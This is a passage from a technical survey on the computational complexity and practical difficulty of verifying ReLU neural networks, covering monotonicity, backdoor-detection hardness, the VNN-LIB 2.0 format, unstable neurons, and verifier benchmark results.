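reaches 1 if the formula is satisfiable and is 0 for every input otherwise. Wurm adds an input t between 0 and 1 and defines the output as ReLU(g(z) − t). If g is always 0, so is the output, and the network is monotone in t. If g(z) = 1 for some z, the output falls from 1 to 0 as t rises from 0 to 1. The network is therefore monotone in t exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. For equivalence, it is enough to compare g with a network that always outputs 0.

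Wurm had already classified monotonicity in 2025, in a study of rules extracted from trained networks. The new proof constructs the network from ReLUs alone. Monotonicity matters in practice because regulators require it in areas such as credit scoring and insurance pricing, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. Robustness verifiers can check it once a front end duplicates the network and links the copies' inputs.

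Queries in the same complexity class can have very different running times. A one-run query with 30 unstable neurons has about 10^9 combinations of phases, while a two-run query with 30 unstable neurons in each run has about 10^18. Both numbers grow exponentially with the size of the network, and complexity classes do not distinguish between them.

### "There is" and "for every"

All the properties so far concern every input or every tuple of inputs, so a fixed number of runs is enough to refute them. Other properties mix "there is" with "for every". This is called quantifier alternation, and it is independent of arity.

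N illustrates how much the order matters. For every x2 between −1 and 1, setting x1 = −x2 makes the output 0. But no single x1 makes the output 0 for every x2. Even the best choice, x1 = 0, gives outputs up to 1.

Two properties of arity 2 can differ in the same way. One property requires every input from the square [0, 1]² to give the same output as every input from the square [−1, 0]². It is false, because N(1, 1) = 2 and N(0, 0) = 0. The other property requires only that every input from one square give the same output as some input from the other. It is true, because the outputs on both squares range from 0 to 2.

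Wurm calls an approximate version of the second requirement output indistinguishability. It means that an observer who sees only the output cannot tell, beyond a tolerance δ, which of two groups an input came from. Refuting it requires an input from one group and a proof that no input from the other group has a similar output, so a pair of inputs is not enough. Wurm considers this property more useful for trained networks than exact non-interference, which almost any network fails by a tiny margin if the secret correlates with anything in its training data. Verifying output indistinguishability is in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, but whether it is complete for that level is open.

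Backdoors have the opposite order of quantifiers: there is a patch of pixels, called the trigger, that makes the network assign every image the same target label. For a fixed trigger, this is an ordinary single-run property. The difficulty comes from the number of possible triggers, which is 16^9, or about 69 billion, for a patch of nine pixels with 16 grey levels each.

When each pixel can take only finitely many values, detecting a backdoor is complete for Σ₂ᵖ. This is the class of problems that ask whether there is a p such that every x passes some check, where p and x are short and the check takes polynomial time.

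Wurm's proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a 3-SAT formula with two groups of variables, u and v, has some choice of u that makes it false for every v. The trigger sets the inputs for u to 0 or 1. The network counts satisfied clauses and gives the target label if the count is below m − ½, where m is the number of clauses. Take the formula (u or v) and (u or not v), for which the threshold is 1.5. With u = 0, at most one clause can be true, so the network gives the target label for every v, and u = 0 is a backdoor trigger. With u = 1, both clauses are always true, so the network never gives the target label.

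Polynomially many calls to a robustness verifier are probably not always enough to detect backdoors, even if each call can depend on earlier answers. Each call answers a coNP question. If polynomially many calls were always enough, the same procedure would solve every problem in Σ₂ᵖ. The polynomial hierarchy, which has a higher level for each additional alternation of "there is" and "for every", would then collapse, so further alternations would add no difficulty. Most complexity theorists do not expect this collapse, although nobody has ruled it out.

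This is a worst-case claim. A search that tries likely triggers first can confirm a backdoor with one verifier call if it guesses correctly. But to prove that a network has no backdoor, the search must exclude every trigger, which in the worst case is expected to take more than polynomially many calls.

The proof depends on restricting pixels to finitely many values. If the trigger can use any real value, it can set an input to ½, where both a variable and its negation count as false. For example, the formula "u or not u" is always true, but at u = ½ the network counts no satisfied clause and gives the target label. This creates a backdoor that no trigger of zeros and ones produces. The real-valued problem is still in Σ₂ᵖ, but nobody knows whether it is as hard as the finite version.

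Many detection tools use gradients to search for triggers, so they treat pixel values as continuous. Wurm suggests that this may be why they sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. This remains a conjecture, because the evidence comes from a constructed formula rather than a trained network.

### Multi-run properties in VNN-LIB 2.0

Until recently, the standard language for verification problems could not express any of these comparisons directly, because VNN-LIB 1.0 allowed only one network with one input and one output. Users had to merge the copies of the network into a single file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony et al., 2026) criticises this merging because the verifier then cannot share bounds between the copies, and it checks a different file from the one engineers deploy. Conditions that involved both inputs and outputs also needed workarounds. For example, the network in LinearizeNN,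 a competition benchmark, has extra connections that carry its inputs through to the output layer.

Version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard, announced in December 2025 (Daggitt, 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*), allows several networks in one query. Each network has its own named inputs and outputs, and constraints can combine these variables freely. To check N for monotonicity, a query declares the network twice, and the verifier searches for inputs with x′1 ≥ x1 and x′2 = x2 that give a lower output in the second run.

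A specification can declare how two networks are related. "Equal-to" means that both use the same model file, as for monotonicity and global robustness. "Isomorphic-to" means that they have the same structure but possibly different weights, as after retraining or rounding. A verifier can use these relations to match neurons and transfer bounds from one network to the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to make verification much more efficient but do not measure the gains.

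The new version still has no quantifiers. Every query is a check for inputs that satisfy all the constraints, so a tool that looks for backdoors has to run its own search over triggers and send a separate query for each candidate.

Verifiers do not have to support the whole language. A tool can declare that it accepts only queries with one network, so its developers can adopt the new format without adding self-composition. The VNN-LIB project maintains a database of verifiers' capabilities by installing each registered tool and running a command that lists the tool's supported features.

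The 2026 verification competition was the first to include benchmarks in the new format, version 2.0. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that every regular-track benchmark was available in both versions, and tools could fall back on version 1.0 when they reached a construct they did not support. Two extended-track benchmarks, both based on the ACAS Xu networks, existed only in version 2.0. One tests monotonicity and the other compares isomorphic networks. Each has 50 queries, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds.

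Six of the 13 tools entered both benchmarks: α,β-CROWN, CORA, n2v, PyRAT, SuperSimple and vibecheck. A tool can enter a benchmark without solving it, and the tools differ greatly in method. SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal baseline that attempts an attack, computes bounds and stops without splitting. PyRAT's developers extended it to handle several inputs and networks, using zonotopes that preserve the relations between them. Separate bounds on N are so loose because they lose these relations.

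## Model complexity: size, depth, width and unstable neurons

The number of parameters, the usual measure of a network's size, is a poor predictor of how hard the network is to verify. Four other measures matter more: the number of neurons, the depth (the number of hidden layers), the width (the number of neurons in the widest hidden layer) and the number of unstable neurons. The number of unstable neurons depends on the input region and the available bounds as well as on the network. The running example N has nine parameters, including biases, and two neurons in one hidden layer. Both neurons are unstable on [−1, 1]² but stable on [0, 1]².

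These measures can differ widely within one network. VGG-16, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. One fully connected layer has 103 million of them but only 4,096 neurons. The first convolutional layer has fewer than 2,000 parameters but 3.2 million neurons, because it applies the same weights at every position in the image. If an attacker may change only one pixel, at most 576 of these neurons can be unstable, because each of the layer's 64 filters covers squares of three by three pixels, so only nine neurons per filter receive the changed pixel.

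### One binary variable per unstable neuron

A mixed-integer linear program can represent a ReLU exactly. Sälzer and Lange describe an encoding for a neuron with argument z and output y, where z lies between −M⁻ and M⁺. It adds a real variable s and a binary variable b, which must be 0 or 1:

z = y − s, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ M⁺·(1 − b) and s ≤ M⁻·b.

If b = 0, then s must be 0, so y = z and the neuron is active. If b = 1, then y must be 0 and the neuron is inactive. The encoding needs finite limits on z, which exist for every neuron if the precondition bounds every input.

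A stable neuron needs no binary variable. If the bounds show that z is never negative, the verifier can write y = z, and if they show that z is never positive, it can write y = 0. A network with m unstable neurons therefore needs m binary variables. These variables allow 2^m combinations of phases, but often most of those combinations can't occur for any input.

Tight limits on z help even when the neuron stays unstable. A mixed-integer solver usually starts by letting b take any value from 0 to 1. The last two constraints then combine to

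y/M⁺ + s/M⁻ ≤ 1.

For the left-hand neuron of N on [−1, 1]², both limits are 2, and this becomes y ≤ z/2 + 1, the sloping upper line from the first section. Limits of 100 are also correct, but they give y ≤ z/2 + 50, which is almost useless.

General mixed-integer solvers work for small networks, and Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN still uses a mixed-integer encoding for these networks. According to *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), such solvers scale too poorly to help with large networks. The paper's method, BICCOS, derives extra constraints from the verifier's own search. For example, if the verifier has proved that no counterexample has the first neuron active and the second inactive, the constraint b1 + (1 − b2) ≥ 1 excludes this combination from the rest of the search.

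### Limits on structure that do not help

Limiting a network's depth, number of inputs or width does not make verification easy in the worst case. For depth, Sälzer and Lange prove that finding counterexamples is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. It stays NP-hard even if the weights and biases can take only three values: one negative number, zero and one positive number.

One layer is enough because all the ReLUs in the earlier reduction from 3-SAT can be in the same layer, and the output adds up the terms for the clauses and inputs. Each clause contributes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is at most 1. Each input contributes |x − ½| − ½, which is 0 if x is 0 or 1 and negative in between. For m clauses, the output reaches m only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

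Verification is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited, as Froese and colleagues show. This also affects neural additive models, which give each input its own small network and add up the results. A verifier can treat each input separately, because the maximum of such a sum is the sum of the separate maxima. Even so, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that, for real-valued inputs, it is coNP-hard to check whether fixing some of the inputs guarantees the model's classification. If each input has only a short list of possible values, the check takes polynomial time, because a verifier can run each small network on every value.

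Networks with one neuron per layer are easy to verify. As a single input x increases, the value entering each ReLU either never falls or never rises, so it changes sign at most once and each ReLU adds at most one bend. A network with L hidden layers therefore has at most L + 1 linear pieces. Two papers from autumn 2026 prove that verification is NP-complete for networks four neurons wide.

### A 3-SAT formula in a network four neurons wide

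The earlier reductions use at least one neuron for each variable of the formula, so they do not work when the width is fixed. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* instead encodes all the truth values in one real input x. In base 4, x has the digit 1 for each true variable and 3 for each false one. If X1 is true and X2 is false, x is 0.13 in base 4, which is 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16.

The network first has to read the leading digit. With ordinary binary digits this would be impossible, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = ½ and a ReLU network is continuous. In the base-4 code, numbers that start with 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and numbers that start with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. The function

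D(x) = 1 + 8·ReLU(x − ½) − 8·ReLU(x − ¾)

equals 1 up to ½ and 3 from ¾ onwards, and rises in the gap between them, where no valid code lies. Then 4x − D(x) removes the digit. For x = 7/16, D(x) is 1 and the remainder is ¾, which is 0.3 in base 4, so the next digit is 3.

To evaluate the formula, the network passes two numbers from layer to layer, one encoding the truth values and the other recording which clauses are satisfied. It processes the clauses one at a time and updates the record when a digit makes one of the clause's literals true. A third neuron in each layer does the intermediate arithmetic. If every input were a valid code, three neurons per layer would be enough.

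But the verifier may choose any x from 0 to 1. At x = 5/8, for example, D(x) is 2, which means neither true nor false. No continuous function can turn every x into a valid code without giving the same code each time, so the network has to detect invalid inputs. A simplified map shows how:

- F(x) = 4x − 1 for x from ¼ to ½
- F(x) = 4x − 3 for x from ¾ to 1
- F(x) = 1 elsewhere, except for a steep fall to 0 just below ¼ and just below ¾.

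F removes a valid leading digit and maps almost every number with an invalid leading digit to 1. Since F(1) = 1, those numbers then stay at 1. With two variables, F maps the valid code 7/16 to ¾ and then to 0. It maps the invalid input 5/8 to 1 in the first step, and 3/8, which is 0.12 in base 4, to ½ and then to 1. An input passes the test if applying F once per variable gives 0.

The steep falls are unavoidable because F must be continuous, and they let a few invalid inputs pass. The full construction handles these with another component that restores well-formed digits. It must also control small errors, because removing a digit multiplies any error by four. For n variables and m clauses, errors can grow by a factor of about 4^(mn). The paper shows that weights with polynomially many digits are precise enough. A fourth neuron carries the test result to the last layer, where the network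 combines it with the record of satisfied clauses. Some input then reaches the target output exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Whether verification is also hard at widths 2 and 3, with any input from 0 to 1 allowed, is an open question.

*Iterated Narrow Networks*, the second paper, studies a network four neurons wide that repeatedly receives its own output as input, like a controller that acts step after step. Such a network can simulate any computer program. The difficulty of verification depends on how many steps are allowed. If the limit is polynomial in the size of the problem, verification is NP-complete. If the limit is written in decimal, so that ten digits can specify billions of steps, verification is complete for NEXP, the counterpart of NP with exponential instead of polynomial time. If there is no limit, no algorithm can decide the problem.

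### When depth and input dimension are both fixed

Verification takes polynomial time if the depth ℓ and the number of inputs d are both fixed, because listing all linear regions takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps. Fixing only one leaves the other in the exponent. Even with both fixed, the number of steps can be huge. With two hidden layers and five inputs, the exponent is 10, so n = 100 gives about 10^20 steps.

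Depth is in the exponent because each layer can fold the results of the one before. Consider

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

As x goes from 0 to 1, T(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying T a second time produces two such peaks, and each further application doubles the number. After 20 applications, the network has 40 neurons and 2^20 linear pieces, more than a million. A network with the same input and a single hidden layer of 40 neurons has at most 41 pieces.

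### How depth loosens the bounds

A verifier computes each layer's bounds from those of the layer before, so errors accumulate. Applying T repeatedly shows this, because the true output always lies between 0 and 1. For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for the first neuron and [0, ½] for the second, which bounds T(x) by [−2, 2]. The second application gives [−6, 4] and the third [−14, 8]. After ten applications, the interval bound is [−2046, 1024].

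Loose bounds also make more neurons unstable. The argument of ReLU(x) in T is never negative, so this neuron is always active. But from the second application onwards, the interval bound on its argument includes negative numbers, so the verifier must treat the neuron as unstable. Tighter bounds can reduce the number of unstable neurons without changing the network or the property.

Sloping lines give tighter bounds than intervals here. With the pair of parallel lines from the first section, the bound on T(x) is exactly [0, 1], and it stays [0, 1] at every depth. However, after a single application of T, the relaxation allows every output in this range for every x, so it no longer captures how the output depends on the input. The verifier has to split to prove any property that relies on this dependence.

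Verification timed out more often on the deeper networks in the tests by Afzal and colleagues, but those networks also differed from the shallower ones in number of neurons and in what they had learned, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

### More unstable neurons, same function

A cleaner experiment makes neurons unstable without changing the function that the network computes. Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, present a tool that does this, called ReluSplitter. It takes a stable neuron whose argument z lies between l and u, picks a number τ between l and u, and replaces the neuron with three others:

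a = ReLU(z − τ), b = ReLU(τ − z) and y = ReLU(a − b + τ).

Since a − b always equals z − τ, the new output y equals ReLU(z), as before. But z − τ can have either sign, so both a and b are unstable. They are the pair of opposed ReLUs from N, subtracted instead of added. For a convolutional layer, the tool splits a whole filter and chooses τ to make it unstable at as many image positions as possible.

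In one of Li and Nguyen's examples, a network with two inputs has two unstable neurons and a stable one whose argument lies between 3 and 7. Splitting the stable neuron at τ = 4.5 replaces it with two unstable neurons, a and b, which raises the number of phase combinations from 4 to 16. Few of the added combinations matter, because b is inactive whenever a is active. The four unstable neurons change phase along only three lines, which divide the plane into at most seven regions.

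The split also adds neurons and a layer, which could itself slow a verifier. Li and Nguyen therefore built a control version of each network with the same extra neurons and layer, but with settings that create no new instability. They selected problems that the verifiers could solve quickly, and gave the verifiers three times the original time limit for both new versions. The table shows additional time as a multiple of the original time, so 0 means no change and 1 means twice as long. NeuralSAT is a verifier that combines bound propagation with techniques from solvers for logical formulas.

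| Benchmark | Verifier | Control, mean | Split, mean | Split, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 0.25 | 1.84 | 0.42 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| ACAS Xu | nnenum | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Digits, fully connected | α,β-CROWN | 0.07 | 11.61 | 0.10 |
| Digits, fully connected | Marabou | −0.23 | 5.59 | 0.72 |
| Digits, fully connected | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 5.39 | 0.29 |
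| Digits, fully connected | nnenum | 0.58 | 6.49 | 3.73 |
| Photographs, convolutional (Oval21) | α,β-CROWN | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.87 |
| Photographs, convolutional (Oval21) | NeuralSAT | 0.11 | 8.83 | 1.63 |
| Photographs, residual | α,β-CROWN | 3.05 | 6.23 | 0.06 |
| Photographs, residual | NeuralSAT | 0.07 | 3.94 | 0.88 |

In most rows, the control version takes about as long as the original, while the split version takes much longer on average, so instability accounts for most of the slowdown and size for little. The main exception is α,β-CROWN on the residual networks. It timed out on some control versions but solved the original and split versions quickly.

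The medians are much lower than the means because many of the problems were trivial, and on those the verifiers spent most of their time starting up. Harder problems tended to slow down more, but many of them reached the time limit, which hides part of the effect. The largest slowdowns, up to a factor of about 186, typically came from easy problems, which had more room to slow down before reaching the limit. Li and Nguyen reran 55 timed-out split problems on photographs with 20 minutes for each, and the verifiers solved only 7.

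Splitting had almost no effect on α,β-CROWN for ACAS Xu, possibly because verifiers commonly split inputs on these networks, and a smaller input box can fix the phases of a and b together.

These slowdowns come from the way the network is written, because the function and the property are the same in all three versions. A verifier that detected the opposed pairs could merge them again. Verifiers have also improved since then. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and another tool solved all 120 ReluSplitter problems.

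### Reducing the number of unstable neurons

Engineers can make a network easier to verify by training it to have fewer unstable neurons. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews the early work. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards stability. Other researchers replaced the ReLUs of stable neurons with linear functions. Both approaches change the network, so the proof applies to the modified network, not the original.

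Certified training, which makes provable bounds part of the training objective, also aims to ease verification. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained in this way, each tested with α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property:

| Photographs and radius | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust and correct | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
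| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wider | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wider | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Widening the network more than doubled the timeouts at a radius of 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255. The networks trained for the larger radius also timed out less often, although a larger region usually makes a given network harder to verify. This is probably because training for a larger radius makes the network's behaviour easier to bound. However, it also reduces accuracy from about 84% to 57%.

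A verifier can also find stable neurons during the search, without changing the network. Fixing the phase of one neuron restricts the inputs, and other neurons may become stable on the remaining inputs, as the second neuron of N does. Duong and colleagues' verifier, VeriStable, looks for such neurons after every split. It first computes quick bounds and then tightens them with linear programming.

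Duong and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two inputs and four hidden neurons. The quick bounds put one neuron's pre-activation value between −0.16 and 0.9. Linear programming raises the lower limit to 0, so the neuron is always active and the verifier never has to split on it. The verifier then splits on another neuron, proves the inactive case at once, and needs to do further work only on the active case.

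VeriStable solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT, the verifier it extends. Better detection of stable neurons explains only part of that gain, which also includes the effects of parallel search and of restarts that keep what the search has already learned. Clip-and-Verify, described in the section on input dimensions, later made it much faster to update bounds on intermediate neurons during the search.

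### Floating-point and quantised networks

A property proved for a network in real arithmetic may not hold when the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with SoftSign, the activation function x/(|x| + 1). In real arithmetic, SoftSign is monotone, meaning its value never falls as x rises. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029.

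In a large network, many such errors can add up, and they depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 gives 0, because representable numbers of this size are 8 apart and the 1 is lost in rounding, while (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 gives 1. Two programs that run the same network on the same input can therefore produce different outputs. Manino and colleagues cite studies in which these differences were large enough to invalidate many proofs from existing verifiers.

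Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026, under which the input must satisfy the precondition exactly and the organisers recompute the output in a fixed software environment. If the output meets the conditions for a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets points, but its result does not count against another tool's proof.

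One could avoid the problem by verifying the program code itself. Manino and colleagues tested this with NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 verification problems written in C with known answers. The problems range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, eight general-purpose software verifiers gave the correct answer on only 11% of the problems and a wrong answer on 3%. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Supplying explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh hardly helped.

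The PSPACE-hardness result for quantised networks mentioned earlier comes from *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020). The result is for bit-vector specifications, which can refer to individual bits, and it seemed to show that quantisation makes verification harder. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) show in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that whether it does depends on how the problem describes the arithmetic.

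If a network's weights are already stored in the number format it computes with, finding a counterexample is NP-complete for both linear and bit-vector specifications. Each number in a counterexample then has only as many bits as a weight, so the counterexample is short enough to serve as a certificate.

The complexity is higher when the problem specifies a network with exact fractions as weights and, separately, the number of bits to use. A bit count of 1000000 takes seven digits to write but gives every number in the computation a million bits, so even a single input can be exponentially longer than the problem. With bit-vector specifications, this version is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point arithmetic and for floating-point arithmetic with a fixed exponent size. For general floating-point arithmetic, it is PSPACE-hard and in NEXP. Real chips use 8, 16 or 32 bits, so the NP-complete version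 describes them better.

### The largest networks now verified

VGG-16 had the most parameters of any network in the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's robustness properties, which allow small changes to as few as one or as many as all 150,528 pixel values. The tool also settled all 32 properties of a set of lattice networks with only two inputs but up to 67 million parameters, many of them zero.

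Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. On vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 robustness properties for changes of at most 1/255 per pixel value. The attention layers multiply unknowns (see the section on non-linear operations). The benchmark also excludes properties that a simple bound could prove, so this success rate is not directly comparable with the one for VGG-16. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties. No one found a counterexample to any, but the competition does not yet require tools to supply proofs that others can check.

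For text, the competition covered only small classifiers with 128 hidden neurons. A language model converts each sentence into a vector, the vector is reduced to 30 numbers, and the classifier labels the result. The proofs cover boxes of these vectors around known sentences and their paraphrases. They do not cover the language model, so a new paraphrase may produce a vector outside the verified box.

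## How the factors combine in measured difficulty

Two benchmarks that differ in difficulty usually also differ in size, training, input dimension and radius, so comparing them rarely shows which factor is responsible. *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification* (Xu, Shriver and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduced GDVB, a program that generates benchmarks by varying several factors systematically.

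To choose its factors, the study changed one candidate at a time on small digit classifiers and looked for an effect on at least one verifier. All nine candidates had an effect: the number of neurons, the number of layers, the type of layer, the activation function, the number of inputs, the range of each input, the radius of the property, the image at its centre and the learned weights. Even with everything else equal, ten copies of one network trained from different random starting weights differed in how many properties a verifier could settle.

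The effects depended on the verifier. A larger radius slowed Reluplex but not Neurify, which propagates symbolic intervals. The number of inputs did not affect Reluplex, but BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, settled more properties on networks with more inputs. Those networks had also learned different weights, so this does not show that the extra inputs themselves helped.

GDVB starts from a seed, which is a real network with a property, and produces variants of it. It varies seven factors, each at five or six levels, which gives 112,500 combinations. To reduce that number, it uses a covering array, a list of combinations in which every permitted pair of levels from two different factors occurs at least once. For example, three factors, each set to 50% or 100%, have eight combinations, but four are enough to cover every pair: (100, 100, 100), (100, 50, 50), (50, 100, 50) and (50, 50, 100).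 GDVB then trains a network for each combination in the list to imitate the seed network.

For DAVE-2, a steering network with about 82,000 neurons, GDVB produced 44 problems. Nine verifiers each had four hours per problem. The best two, Neurify and a version of ERAN, solved fewer than half of the problems, and BaB solved none. Reluplex handled networks with many fully connected layers but not those with convolutional layers or many neurons. Planet, another early verifier, did better on those. Xu and colleagues did not try to rank the factors or test whether they act independently, and 44 problems would be too few to do either for seven factors.

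Later work used GDVB mainly as a source of hard problems. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduced NeuralSAT, used it to generate 60 hard problems from a photograph classifier. For VeriStable, Duong and colleagues combined 38 generated networks with 16 properties, ran two verifiers on all 608 combinations for up to 200 seconds each, and kept 90 hard problems. Keeping only hard problems helps compare verifiers, but it removes the easy ones needed to see when a factor starts to matter.

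### Problems with known answers

If every verifier times out on a problem, nobody knows whether the property is true or has a counterexample that is hard to find. Li and Nguyen's ReluSplitter makes an existing problem harder without changing its answer, but only by adding unstable neurons. VeriStress-GT, which Troxell and colleagues released in May 2026, builds networks that are robust by design and can be made harder to verify in several ways.

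The two neurons of N show how one construction works. Add 0.1 to both arguments and take the larger output:

max(ReLU(x1 + x2 + 0.1), ReLU(−x1 − x2 + 0.1)).

The two arguments always add up to 0.2, so one of them is at least 0.1, and so is the result. On [−1, 1]², however, both neurons are unstable and either can output 0, so a verifier that bounds them separately cannot exclude a result of 0. Troxell and colleagues call this construction "mutually exclusive activation patterns" (MEAP). Their networks have 100 inputs and up to 128 such pairs, and the score of the correct label is the smallest result among the pairs.

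The other constructions guarantee robustness in different ways:

- **Exact radius.** A mixed-integer program computes a small network's exact robustness radius, and the problem uses a slightly smaller radius.
- **Input corners.** The competing labels' scores are convex functions, which reach their maximum at a corner of the input box, so evaluating the corners proves the property.
- **Paired biases.** The network adds up terms of the form ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) with b > c. These are never negative, because a ReLU never falls as its argument rises.
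- **Constant on the box.** The first layers map the whole input box to a single point, so the layers behind them, however many there are, produce a constant output.
- **Deep contraction.** Each convolutional layer shrinks differences between inputs by a fixed factor.
- **Attention.** In one version, each token's highest attention score always belongs to the same token. In the other, which uses no softmax, one token receives most of the weight.
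- **Polynomial.** The centre of the input box lies just far enough from a point on the decision boundary for the box not to reach that point.

The answers for the polynomial networks are less certain than the rest because another part of the boundary could still pass through the box. Troxell and colleagues searched numerically for one from 50 random starting points and discarded the problem if they found it, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

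### The Difficulty Profile

Troxell and colleagues also propose five measurements that describe a robustness problem without running a verifier. The measurements are based on the margin μ(x), the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds the next highest score. The network is robust if μ is positive on the whole input box. In the formulas, x1, …, xn are inputs sampled from the box, L is the interval lower bound on μ, and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

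- **Minimum margin:** M = the smallest μ(xi). A small positive value means that the problem is close to having a counterexample.
- **Interval gap:** G = (M − L)/(|M| + η). This compares the looseness of the interval bound with the margin.
- **Unstable fraction:** U = the number of unstable neurons divided by the number of all neurons with a non-linear activation. A smooth neuron counts as unstable if its slope varies by more than a set threshold.
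- **Local-region complexity:** A = log(number of distinct gradients of μ at the samples), after dividing the gradients by the largest gradient size and rounding them to a grid.
- **Effective gradient dimension:** d_eff = the average over the samples of (Σ|gj|)²/(Σgj² + η), where g1, …, gd are the components of the gradient. It is about 1 if only one input affects the margin and r if r inputs affect it equally.

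For the property N(x) ≤ c, the margin is c − N(x). If the samples include the corners of the square, the profile is:

| Measurement | N(x) ≤ 3 on [0, 1]² | N(x) ≤ 3 on [−1, 1]² | N(x) ≤ 2.1 on [−1, 1]² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Interval gap | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Unstable fraction | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Local-region complexity | 0 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Effective gradient dimension | 2 | 2 | 2 |

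The interval bound is equally loose in the last two columns, but G is ten times as large in the last column because the margin is a tenth as large. The measurements therefore overlap. The effective gradient dimension counts input coordinates, so it is 2 for N and d for the version with d inputs. It differs from the effective dimension defined earlier, which is 1 for N because only the direction of x1 + x2 matters.

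Several factors combine in a bound that Troxell and colleagues prove for smooth networks. Suppose that the gradient of μ changes at a rate of at most β, that its largest size is K, and that the box has radius ε. The number of affine pieces needed to approximate μ to within τεK is then, up to a constant that depends on the norm, at most

(1 + √(2βε/(τK)))^d.

The upper limit on the number of pieces has the number of inputs, d, in its exponent and the box's radius and the function's curvature, β, in its base. Extra inputs therefore raise the limit much more when the box is large or the function is strongly curved. If the function is affine, β is 0 and one piece is enough for any d. A particular network may need far fewer pieces than the limit.

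Troxell and colleagues tried more than a dozen other measurements and rejected them. They dropped the number of parameters because it does not separate easy large networks from hard small ones, and the number of layers because depth affects difficulty only through bounds, instability and regions.

### What five verifiers solved

Five verifiers had 10 minutes for each of 225 problems. The table shows how many they proved. A dash means that the verifier did not support the network's operations.

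| Construction | Problems | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEAP | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | – |
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Input corners | 22 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 19 | – |
| Paired biases | 46 | 36 | 34 | 35 | 36 | 31 |
| Constant on the box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Deep contraction | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Attention with a dominant token | 18 | 18 | – | 18 | – | – |
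| Attention with fixed ordering | 17 | 17 | – | 17 | 17 | – |
| Polynomial | 22 | 16 | – | 11 | 0 | – |
| Total | 225 | 193 | 122 | 188 | 160 | 105 |

(Troxell and colleagues give a total of 102 for nnenum, three fewer than their counts for the separate constructions.)

α,β-CROWN has the highest total, partly because it supports every construction. On the exact-radius problems, NeuralSAT and nnenum both did better. Verifiers that solved the same problems also took very different times. The 50 contraction problems took nnenum 2 seconds each on average and NeuralSAT almost 4 minutes. All the tests ran on a server with ordinary processors, which puts tools designed for graphics processors, such as α,β-CROWN, at a disadvantage.

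Marabou reported counterexamples for five problems, NeuralSAT for two and nnenum for one, all contradicting the known labels. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerance. When the radius was 0.999 times the exact robustness radius, several verifiers reported a violation that lies just outside the box.

A more dangerous error appeared in separate tests with a radius larger than the exact one, where a counterexample must exist. A digit classifier fails if any of the nine wrong labels can win, so the verifier has to check them all. One popular verifier, which the paper does not name, returned only the result for the last label it checked, so it reported a proof when an earlier label could win but the last could not. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Tests using only robust networks could not have exposed it, because a correct verifier would also report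 a proof on them.

### Which measurements go with timeouts

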